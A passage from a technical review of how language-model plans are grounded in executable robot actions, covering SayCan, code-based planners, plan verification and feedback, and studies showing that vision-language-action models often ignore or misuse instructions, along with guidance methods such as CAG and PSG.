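Agents succeeded less often as width increased, whether the task needed few instructions or many. The number of words, objects or verbs in an instruction predicted success less consistently. In these experiments, software monitored the simulator and kept updating the instruction, for example by telling the agent to soak the rag if the agent was holding a dry one. The instruction therefore included the condition for starting the step.

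Agents trained only on the most detailed instructions became dependent on them. They succeeded 34.9% of the time on instructions of width 0, which take at most one action, and 1.0% of the time at width 3. A training mixture that still favoured detailed instructions raised these figures to 50.2% and 34.3%. Agents trained only on coarse instructions also did better at width 3 than those trained only on detailed ones, but partly because they learned to rely on what they saw and pay little attention to the words.

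### Learning the conditions

An agent can also discover the conditions by trying its skills. Konidaris and colleagues had an agent run skills at random in a simulated playroom with a ball, a bell, a light switch and a toy monkey. The agent recorded where each skill could start and where it ended, then trained classifiers to predict both. It learned that it could press the green button only when the light was on and its hand and eye were over the button.

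These classifiers were nearly right, but not accurate enough for the strict test. Moving the hand to the button brings it within 0.05 units horizontally, which is exactly the range required for pressing. From 5,000 positive and negative examples, the agent learned limits of about −0.050 and 0.046 for pressing. A hand at 0.048 could press the button, but the learned condition excludes that position, so a planner that requires certainty would reject a plan that works. With probabilities, the same error only slightly lowers the estimated chance of success.

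The researchers also used the probabilistic method on a real robot, which learned from its camera data, its location and the angles of its joints. One condition it learned corresponds to the cupboard door being open, and the robot needed this to determine whether it could pick up the bottle inside. The robot already had its skills and could tell which ones it could start in its current state, but it had to learn to predict this for states it had not yet reached.

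In *From semantics to execution* (Eppe, Nguyen and Wermter, 2019), people wrote the preconditions and effects of each abstract action, and a robot learned the movements through reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, the robot has to grasp a rake and use it to pull in a block that is out of reach. Because the preconditions are given, the robot doesn't have to discover that it needs the rake first, but it depends on its programmers to have thought of every condition that matters.

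Recent theoretical work derives the conditions from a formal model. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) describes each abstract action as a program of low-level actions, and defines when an abstract model matches the detailed one closely enough that an agent can plan in the abstract model and execute the plan in the detailed one. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) gives a method for automatically computing the preconditions and effects of abstract actions, for a restricted class of programs. Both start from an exact description of what every low-level action does. A phone assistant that sees only screenshots has no such description of the apps it operates, so it would have to learn the conditions from its own attempts or from text.

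## Turning a language model's plan into actions that can be executed

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked GPT-3 how to carry out 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. On average, people judged 78% of its plans correct, compared with 70% of plans written by other people. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans would run in a simulated home.

The simulator, VirtualHome, accepts 42 kinds of action, such as "walk", "open" and "grab", combined with the names of objects it recognises. For each task, GPT-3 received an example of a different task with its steps, then continued the text with steps for the new one. It had no information about the home itself. Its plans failed for several reasons:

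- The phrasing didn't fit the format, as in "I first walk to the bedroom".
- VirtualHome had no such action or object, as in "microwave the chocolate milk".
- The verb was wrong for the object, as in "open TV" for "switch on TV".
- The plan skipped a step that people take for granted, such as opening the fridge before grabbing the milk.

A person could follow instructions with any of these faults, so the people who judged the plans had little reason to mark them down.

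### The nearest admissible action

The researchers' repair replaces each step that the language model writes with the most similar admissible action. They first listed all 47,522 actions that VirtualHome allows, counting every permitted combination of verb and object. A second, smaller language model then turned each action into an embedding, $f(a)$. At each step, GPT-3 proposes several phrases $\hat{a}$, and the system chooses the admissible action $a$ with the highest score:

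$$\max_{\hat{a}} \left[ \frac{f(\hat{a}) \cdot f(a)}{\lVert f(\hat{a}) \rVert \, \lVert f(a) \rVert} + \beta P(\hat{a}) \right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. $P(\hat{a})$ is the average log probability that GPT-3 gives to the words of the phrase, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If GPT-3 writes "turn on the television", the similarity might be 0.9 for "switch on television" and 0.6 for "walk to television", so the system picks "switch on television".

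The system then adds the chosen action to the prompt in place of GPT-3's own phrase, and GPT-3 continues from there. This keeps the rest of the plan consistent with what the agent will do. When the researchers translated the steps only after GPT-3 had finished the whole plan, 40% of the plans could be executed, compared with 73% for the full method. The system also chooses an example for the prompt that resembles the new task, such as "shave" when the task is "apply lotion".

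| Source of the plan | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39% | 29% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 with replaced steps | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 18% | 65% |
| Codex with replaced steps | 79% | 55% |
| People using VirtualHome's own actions | 100% | 70% |

The two measures have to be read together. GPT-2 looks more capable than GPT-3 in the first column, but most of its executable plans repeated the example, which was for a different task.

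Replacing the steps made far more plans executable, but people judged fewer plans correct. The drops of 12 and 10 points are not much larger than their uncertainty, since the standard errors are between 5 and 8 points. Still, both models got worse, and Huang and colleagues found two causes. Some phrases, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", contain several actions, but the system had to replace each phrase with a single action. Some plans also stopped early because VirtualHome had no action similar enough to the next step. VirtualHome's limited set of actions probably also restricted the people who wrote plans, so part of the loss comes from the simulator.

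The method compares wording, but actions with opposite effects, such as "switch on" and "switch off", can have similar wording. The score also doesn't depend on the state of the home, so "grab milk" scores the same whether the fridge is open, closed or empty.

### SayCan: useful and possible

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, brought the current state into the choice. Their system, SayCan, controlled a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a list of skills, each a short learned behaviour with a description such as "find a sponge". For an instruction $i$ and a state $s$, SayCan picks the skill $\pi$ with the largest product

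$$p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi) \times p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

where $\ell_\pi$ is the skill's description and $c_\pi$ means that the skill succeeds. A language model supplies the second factor. It doesn't write a step of its own, but scores each description as a possible next line of the plan. This rules out suggestions such as "I can call you a cleaner", because calling a cleaner isn't on the list.

The first factor is the estimated probability that the skill will succeed now. The researchers trained a network to predict each skill's return, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of success.

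Suppose someone says "I spilled something, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

SayCan first has the robot find a sponge, whereas the language model alone would choose to pick up one the robot can't see. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores every skill again. With the sponge in front of the robot, picking it up might have a 0.85 chance of success and easily get the highest score. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

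Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and had people judge the plans and videos of the robot. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%. The move to a real kitchen hardly affected the planning but made the skills less reliable.

Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. Letting the language model write freely and then replacing each step with the most similar skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done, gave 74%. The estimates mattered most for 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as "put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding the can. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with four for the nearest-skill method and two for the language model's scores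 alone.

The language model caused 65% of SayCan's errors, and wrong estimates caused the rest. On long tasks, the model often chose "done" too soon, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple".

A sequence of skills is feasible only if each skill leaves the robot in a state where the next one can start. SayCan doesn't check this, only whether a skill can succeed now. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the skills failed when it used them in sequence. SayCan's estimates of whether a skill would succeed could also be misleading. They came from reinforcement learning even when the robot had learned the skill by imitation, so they could describe a different policy from the one that moved the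 arm.

### Code, formal plans and feedback

Suppose a robot with one arm has to put every cup on a table into a closed drawer. A list of skills is awkward here because the number of cups may not be known in advance. A program can handle this with a loop:

```
open("drawer")
for cup in find_all("cup", "table"):
    pick_up(cup)
    place(cup, "drawer")
```

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems, including Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, in which a language model writes the plan as code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that a general vision-language model could control a robot by generating code, without further training on robot actions.

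Code also discourages synonyms. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into two stages for this reason. The first stage works in ordinary language. If the instruction is to put the clothes in a drawer, it queries the robot's map or camera system for objects that count as clothes, then writes a separate sub-task for each. The second stage translates each sub-task into pseudocode with fixed function names, so that the model writes `move_to` every time instead of sometimes writing `go_to`. HELP is designed for language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on the robot itself.

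But a valid program can still fail. The robot may be unable to reach a cup, and if `pick_up` doesn't report this, the program will go on to the next step and try to put a cup the robot isn't holding in the drawer. The steps can also be in the wrong order. If the robot picks up a cup before opening the drawer, it has no free hand to open the drawer.

A formal planning language can prevent this last mistake. In systems such as LLM+P, the language model describes the situation and the goal in that language, and a classical planning program finds the actions. If the description says that opening a drawer requires an empty hand, the program won't produce a plan that breaks this rule. It can also search many combinations of steps more reliably than a language model that writes one step after another.

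The guarantee applies only to the problem as the language model has translated it. If the translation requires one cup in the drawer instead of all of them, the program will return a valid plan for moving one cup. If the description leaves out a fact, such as a box blocking the drawer, the plan won't account for it, just as the dishwasher robot's plan left out the spatula.

A language model can also look for faulty steps without a formal description. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to criticise a sequence of household actions and another to revise it. The test data were recordings of people directing a simulated robot, which contained mistakes such as switching off a microwave that had never been on. In a single pass, GPT o4-mini found 80% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 22% for a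 simple rule-based checker, and 93% of the actions it flagged were real errors.

Repeating the process helped. With Gemini 2.5 in both roles, the system found 89% of the errors, and 99% of its objections were correct. But the models received only the text of the actions, so they could detect that a step contradicted an earlier one, but not that a box was blocking the drawer. They also sometimes removed useful steps, such as picking up a plate again while setting a table.

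The robot may not discover a problem like the blocked drawer until it tries to open the drawer. Inner Monologue, a successor to SayCan, therefore adds reports of success, failure and changes in the scene to the language model's prompt, so that the model can revise the plan. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for doing this: the original plan may be wrong, a correct step may fail, or the environment may change. Most planners revise either after every action or only after a failure, and researchers seldom explain their choice. Revising more often isn't necessarily better, because the model can make a mistake each time it writes a new plan.

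The model must also use the feedback. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls a simulated robot through tools for looking, moving, grabbing and placing. If the robot can't place an object, the tool reports why, for example that the shelf is already occupied. The agents could complete structured household tasks and adapt their plans, but they also hallucinated success and sometimes failed to acknowledge and complete tasks given in sequence. Because feedback arrives only after the robot has acted, it helps more with errors the robot can correct, such as choosing an occupied shelf, than with irreversible ones, such as breaking a glass.

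### The cost of exact wording

Some agents use much of their computing to phrase decisions they have already made. *HaReCAP* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies ReCAP, an agent that keeps splitting a task into smaller ones until it reaches single actions. In a simulated kitchen, it might arrive at the sub-task "pick up onion1 from board1", but the environment accepts only "Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1". ReCAP therefore calls the language model again, with the task history, the latest observation and formatting instructions, to produce almost the same sentence.

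In successful runs with Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, these calls made up 24% and 30% of all calls on two sets of kitchen tasks, and 46% in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment.

HaReCAP replaces some language model calls with rules taken from earlier successful runs. Each rule links a type of sub-task to a type of action, ignoring the numbers in object names, so "bread12" becomes "bread#". A rule applies only if exactly one admissible action matches the sub-task and its objects. Otherwise, the agent calls the language model as before. Each rule covers a single action because longer routines are more likely to confuse the roles of objects, for example by stacking A on B when the task requires B on A.

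On the ALFWorld tasks that both agents solved, the rules reduced the average number of calls from 30 to 24 and the number of tokens from about 315,000 to 251,000. The overall success rate was nearly unchanged, at 93.3% compared with 94.0%. If 46% of ReCAP's calls, or about 14 per task, only matched sub-tasks to actions, the rules replaced fewer than half of them.

The savings may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues built the kitchen rules from 121 successful ReCAP runs. ReCAP solved 75% and 46% of the tasks in the two kitchen sets, which is also 121 tasks if each set had 100. The rules therefore probably came from the same tasks used for testing.

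### Planners that instruct a robot controller

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) as the controller. A VLA is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It accepts any sentence, so the planner's steps don't have to match a list of admissible actions. But the VLA was trained only on certain sentences, and if an instruction is unlike them, nothing rejects it and the robot acts anyway.

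SayCan's experiments show how much wording can matter, although its controllers were older than current VLAs. The researchers gave the controller 15 instructions that each required a single skill the robot already had, such as "Let go of the coke can", and it carried out none of them. When they first replaced each instruction with the most similar command the controller knew, it succeeded on 60%. When SayCan chose the command in the mock kitchen, it succeeded on all 15.

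The size of each step matters too. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller on recordings cut into pieces of one to three seconds, with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The full recordings also had broad labels, such as "make a sandwich". Neither kind of label prepares the controller for "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich? I'd prefer it without tomatoes". The system has to turn this request into steps of about the right length and leave out the tomatoes.

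To train a planner for this, the researchers showed a vision-language model an image from a recording together with its label, and asked it to invent something a user might have said just before. For the label "pick up the lettuce", it could invent "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planner then learned to produce the label from the image and the invented request, so it learned to give commands that the controller had practised. While the robot works, the planner chooses a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks.

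The researchers compared this planner with GPT-4o, using the same controller for both, on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries. They asked GPT-4o to choose from a list of the controller's most common commands, but it still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". At other times it called every object a plate or a spoon, or told the robot to pick something up when its gripper was already full. Evaluators who didn't know which system they were judging found that Hi Robot's commands fitted the request and the scene over 40% more often on average than GPT-4o's.

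A current model would probably recognise the objects better than GPT-4o did, but a larger model doesn't automatically give commands that a particular controller can follow. Hi Robot's planner had only about 3 billion parameters, so its advantage must have come mainly from training on examples that fitted the robot.

The controller was nearly flawless when a human expert typed the commands, so Shi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from reasoning rather than movement. However, the expert chose the commands that seemed most likely to work, which required knowing what the controller could handle. Hi Robot's planner had no direct way to learn this. If the controller keeps dropping a particular kind of bowl, the planner's training does not teach it to choose a different approach. The researchers suggest giving future planners information about how well the controller completes each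 command.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes a system that divides the work further. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner can check the weather forecast and then tell the controller to "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The controller is a VLA that can write its own smaller steps before it moves. It might write "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and then "move the gripper to the left". The DeepMind team argues that this makes the translation easier, because the model can use its knowledge of language and images to find the small steps and then only has to connect simple phrases to movements. In one test, a water bottle slipped from a robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the controller's next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

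The controller still needed a planner for longer tasks. On eight tasks, such as sorting trash according to local rules or putting a desk back in its original state, the controller alone scored at most 44% for progress. With the team's specialised planner, the scores were often close to 80%. The team also sorted the failures by cause, using the same controller with two different planners:

| Cause of failure | General model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as planner | Specialised planner (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
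|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction to the controller | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller fails to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans and instructions. The table puts these in one category, so it doesn't show how often a sensible plan failed because of its phrasing. The controller also failed less often with the better planner, although it was the same network. This could be chance, or the specialised planner may have given it instructions that were easier to carry out, in which case some failures that look like clumsy movement begin with the planner.

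### Training the language model on the results

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 438 articles on robots and large pretrained models, still lists a lack of semantic and physical grounding among the main challenges. The methods above mostly either add something around an unchanged language model or train the model on recorded examples. Another option is to let the model act and learn from the results.

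Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called GLAM. Their agent moves through a grid world called BabyAI-Text, which describes everything in words and has six commands: "turn left", "turn right", "go forward", "pick up", "drop" and "toggle". At every step, the language model receives a prompt $u$ containing the goal, the observation and the possible commands. GLAM calculates the probability of each command $a$ from its tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$:

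$$p(a \mid u) = \prod_j p(w_j \mid u, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

GLAM then rescales the results so that the probabilities of the six commands add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "turn" a probability of 0.5 and, after "turn", gives "left" 0.4 and "right" 0.3. "Turn left" then gets 0.20 and "turn right" 0.15. GLAM discards the rest of the probability after "turn", which belongs to continuations the environment wouldn't accept, such as "around". If "go forward" gets 0.27 and the other three commands 0.08 in total, the rescaled probability of going forward is $0.27/0.70$, or about 0.39.

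SayCan's language model scores skills in much the same way, but it stays fixed, and a separate network estimates which skills are possible. GLAM trains the language model itself on rewards from the environment, so the model can learn which actions are useful and possible without a separate estimate of success.

This requires the model to evaluate each command separately, which is practical with six commands but would be extremely slow with VirtualHome's 47,522 actions at every step. Learning to choose low-level actions also doesn't guarantee that the agent can combine them in new ways. In the HERAKLES experiments, for instance, the language model that chose such actions directly rarely reached new goals.

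Rewards may also help when a model works out the right choice and then takes a different action, a failure that the other repairs would miss. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) study this "knowing-doing gap" in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, using simple games where the agent presses buttons to collect rewards.

In one example with five buttons, green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5. The agent hasn't tried yellow. With many turns left, it makes sense to try it, but a greedy agent keeps pressing red because red has given the highest reward so far. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, they still chose the greedy action 64% of the time. In games with ten buttons and 50 turns, even the two larger models tried only six or seven of the buttons on average.

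The model wrote its reasoning and its action in the same answer, so the mismatch can't have come from a separate planner or controller misinterpreting the plan. Replacing the action with the nearest admissible one wouldn't help, because "red" is already admissible. An estimate of success like SayCan's wouldn't help either, because the agent can press any button. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the gap between reasoning and action may be narrower in current ones. But the result means that a correct explanation isn't enough to establish that an agent will do the right thing.

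Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. The rewards came from the game, minus 5 points for any answer without a valid action. After training, the models tried more of the buttons and acted on their reasoning more often, but they still explored less well than they could have.

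## Training one network from instruction to movement

A planner can give a VLA a sensible command, such as "pick up the lettuce", but the command only helps if the robot's actions depend on it. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by changing the instruction in a familiar scene. Models that completed about 97% of the tasks they had trained on often still performed the task they had learned for that scene.

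### How a VLA produces a movement

Most VLAs start as vision-language models, which have learned from images and text. Developers then train them to imitate robot demonstrations, each of which pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that completed the task.

Many of the experiments below use a VLA called π0.5. It turns image patches and the words of the instruction into tokens. A part of the network called the action expert reads these tokens through attention and outputs a chunk, a short series of movements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran π0.5 in simulation with ten movements per chunk. The robot executed five movements from each chunk before the network computed a new one from the latest images.

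π0.5 generates a chunk by a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers $A^0$ and changes them in small steps until they form a plausible chunk $A^1$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o, l)$$

Here $o$ stands for the images, $l$ for the instruction and $\delta$ for the step size. The network predicts the velocity $v$, which is the direction and rate at which the numbers should change, not the speed of the arm. During training, software mixes a demonstrated chunk with random noise, and the network learns to predict the chunk minus the noise. If the demonstration moves the arm 3 cm to the right and the noise is −1, the correct velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. Ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$ then add 0.4 each, which takes the value from −1 to 3.

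The noise has nothing to do with the instruction, so the words can affect the movement only through $v$.

### When the scene gives the task away

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. In all of them except Goal, each scene usually has only one task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, explain why this matters by splitting the policy into two factors:

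$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o) \times P(l \mid a, o)$$

The first factor is how likely an action is given the images alone, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. Suppose 98% of the demonstrations in a scene show the bowl being lifted, 2% show the plate being lifted, and the instruction is "pick up the plate". Even if the network scores the fit at 0.9 for reaching for the plate and 0.1 for reaching for the bowl, the products are 0.018 for the plate and 0.098 for the bowl, so the robot would still reach for the bowl about 84% of the time.

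Training may not teach the network even that much about the words. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that if a scene always comes with the same instruction, the second factor is the same for every demonstrated action. The policy then reduces to $P(a \mid o)$. They also give an upper limit on what the words can contribute:

$$I(l; a \mid o) \leq H(l \mid o)$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction adds about the action beyond what is in the images. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing only the images, which is 0 bits if each scene has one instruction and 2 bits if each has four equally common ones.

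*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculated a similar quantity for LIBERO, using tasks instead of instructions, and got an average of 0.88 bits. By its formula, the Goal suite contributes 0.83 bits of this average because its ten tasks share one scene.

To see how far a robot can get without language, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on LIBERO with no instructions at all.

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
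|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal score is about what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time.

These results show that the words were mostly unnecessary, but a network that receives them might still use them. Testing this requires a network trained with instructions.

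### Removing and changing the instruction

Fang and colleagues took models trained normally on LIBERO and tested them without the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 97.1% with the instruction. π0.5 dropped from 96.9% to 51.7%, and its predecessor π0 from 94.2% to 18.5%.

A robot given an empty instruction has nothing to follow, so the researchers also built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 tasks with counterfactual instructions. Each instruction is feasible but is given in a familiar scene where training showed a different task. The table shows how often each model completed the requested task and how often it completed the one from training.

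| Model | New task | Old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

So although π0 needed an instruction to do well on LIBERO, it rarely followed a new one.

Some of these tasks involve unfamiliar objects or several steps, so a robot could fail them for lack of skill. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the old target object from the scene and repeated the new instructions. In the 15 tasks they adapted this way, average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%. The models could therefore do many of these tasks, and the old object had been drawing the arm away. But the models still failed more often than not, so distraction isn't the whole explanation.

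Some parts of an instruction had less effect than others. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, changing one element at a time. π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. It succeeded 29.3% of the time when the instruction named a different object, but failed in all 260 attempts when only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove.

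A word can also affect the movement without the model connecting it to anything in the image. In *BeTTER*, a benchmark introduced in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot must pick one of two objects by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, picking the red object had meant moving down. When the test put the red object at the top, the model GR00T-N1.6 still moved down. It chose correctly every time for the position words and 5% of the time for the colours. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was clearly treating "red" as a command to move down.

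π0.5 did differently on the same test. It often stopped before reaching either object, and its accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%. The researchers suspect that the word favoured one direction and the image the other, so that the two nearly cancelled out in the predicted velocity.

*LA4VLA* (2026) proposes a test that keeps the instruction but removes or swaps the image, to see whether the movement still follows the words. This makes sense for a command that specifies a direction, such as "transport the object horizontally to the left". But for "pick up the red cup", the right direction depends on where the cup is, so a model that moves the same way whatever the image shows has learned the wrong behavior.

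The usual benchmark score doesn't show any of this. *BeTTER* trained two models on LIBERO, one with no earlier training on robot data and one pretrained on both robot and vision-language data. The first scored 97.4% and the second 97.2%. On CALVIN, which tests robots in a setting that training didn't include, the pretrained model completed an average of 4.1 tasks in a row out of five, and the other completed 3.7.

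### Two shortcuts that end in the same place

If someone swaps the milk with another object, the robot may still reach for the milk's old position. It may be repeating what it always did in this scene, whatever the instruction, or it may associate the word "milk" with the place where the milk stood in training. Zhang and colleagues call these the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut.

Moving the object can't tell them apart, because both lead to the same spot. Zhang and colleagues therefore also left the scene alone and asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else in its own training scenes. The two shortcuts now predict different movements:

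| What determines the reach | Target moved, same request | Same scene, new request |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Target's old place | Place of the scene's original task |
| Instruction shortcut | Target's old place | Place where the new target stood in training |
| Visual grounding | Target's current place | New target's current place |

Researchers tested six vision-language-action models on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. This distinguishes choosing the wrong place from failing to grasp the object.

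After the target was moved, five of the models went to its old location in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the target. π0.5 reached it in 42 of 200. When given new requests, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the location for the scene's original task, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 episodes. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 episodes respectively.

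The instruction did change where the π models moved the arm, but it led to a remembered place, so "the robot ignores language" describes these models poorly. An arm that reaches an empty or wrong spot looks equally clumsy whether the model ignores the instruction or links it to a remembered place, but the two shortcuts call for different training data.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in complete movements. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5 and compared each movement with the demonstrations. In 69% of the trials, the robot performed a familiar movement, usually the one for the original task, and in 4% its movement had no coherent pattern. In the trials where a familiar movement could not be correct, the robot still performed one 87% of the time.

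In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and shifted them by 10 cm. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to the shifted position but went for the object that had taken the target's place. This shows that the arm was using vision to guide its reach rather than replaying fixed coordinates, but vision didn't determine which object it reached for.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

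A robot that reaches for an object's old position might have lost the ability to find the named object in an image, or it might find the object without using its location to guide the movement. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the object's name in the instruction to each part of the image. In π0.5, attention to the moved object was 6.4 times the image average, so the attention had followed the object to its new position. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average. Both models had trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but the difference existed before that training.

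Attention alone doesn't show that the network uses this information. The researchers therefore blocked parts of the network and observed what the arm did. In π0.5, an instruction can reach the action tokens, which become the movement, by two routes:

- In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. Information about the word "milk" can thus end up attached to the part of the image that shows the milk.
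- In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the words themselves, without the image in between.

The researchers blocked a pathway by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer. The images and the instruction stayed the same, and the other pathway still worked. For this experiment, they used a stricter count that excluded objects moved to where another task's target stood in training, since a shortcut could also lead there. By this count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.

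| Blocked pathway | Reaches of the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Grounding | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches, so π0.5 does ground the name in the image and use this to guide the arm. But the direct pathway often overrides this grounding by favouring the place where the object stood in training, which is why blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches.

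In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. Both pathways lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary training and testing don't reveal that they can lead to different places.

The explanation doesn't hold for every model. With the direct pathway blocked in π0, the arm still went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. Its weak attention to the moved object suggests there was little grounding to override. Even in π0.5, 64 of 200 episodes is less than a third. The model first has to locate the object in the image from its name, and it barely did so for the BBQ sauce.

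### Amplifying the instruction

If the images dominate the choice of action, a simple remedy is to give the words more weight. Fang and colleagues do this with counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which runs two predictions side by side. One uses the images and the instruction, and the other uses only the images. CAG then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

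Suppose the old target is on the left and the new one on the right. From the images alone, the model predicts a movement of 4 cm to the left, or −4. With the instruction, it predicts −1, a shift of 3 cm to the right that isn't enough to change the direction of the movement. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value the researchers used for π0.5, the result is $-4 + 1.5 \times 3 = 0.5$, so the arm moves 0.5 cm to the right. With $\omega = 1$, the formula returns the model's normal prediction.

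The image-only prediction can come from the same model with its instruction deleted, which requires no training, or from a second model trained without language. On LIBERO-CF, the first version raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. The second also reduced completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Old-task completions fell by about 25 points while new-task success rose by under 9, so in many of the trials where the robot no longer completed the old task, it didn't complete the new one either.

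On a real robot, the second version raised the success rate by 17 points on average, with ten trials per instruction. It took about 133 milliseconds instead of 80 to compute a chunk and used nearly twice the memory. Setting $\omega$ too high makes the movements inaccurate. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that CAG can't give the model a skill it never learned.

CAG also causes a problem if a model has the instruction shortcut, because it amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the tendency to go to the remembered place. When Zhang and colleagues applied the version of CAG without extra training to π0.5 and moved the alphabet soup, the robot reached the soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. It mostly went to the butter, which was where the soup used to be.

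### Amplifying one route and suppressing the other

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, pathway-separated guidance (PSG), treats the two routes differently. At each step of flow matching, it computes the velocity $v$ as usual, then once with each pathway blocked. The differences give the effect of each pathway:

$$v_g = v - v_{\text{no grounding}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{no direct}}$$

(For $v_g$, PSG blocks only the link between the main camera's image and the names of objects.) The new velocity is

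$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. Take an invented case in which the moved object is on the right, the old place is on the left, and $v = -0.5$, so the arm is heading left. Blocking the grounding pathway gives −0.6, so grounding contributes $v_g = 0.1$, a small push to the right. Blocking the direct pathway gives −0.1, so that pathway contributes $v_d = -0.4$. PSG therefore predicts $-0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.4$, and the arm heads right.

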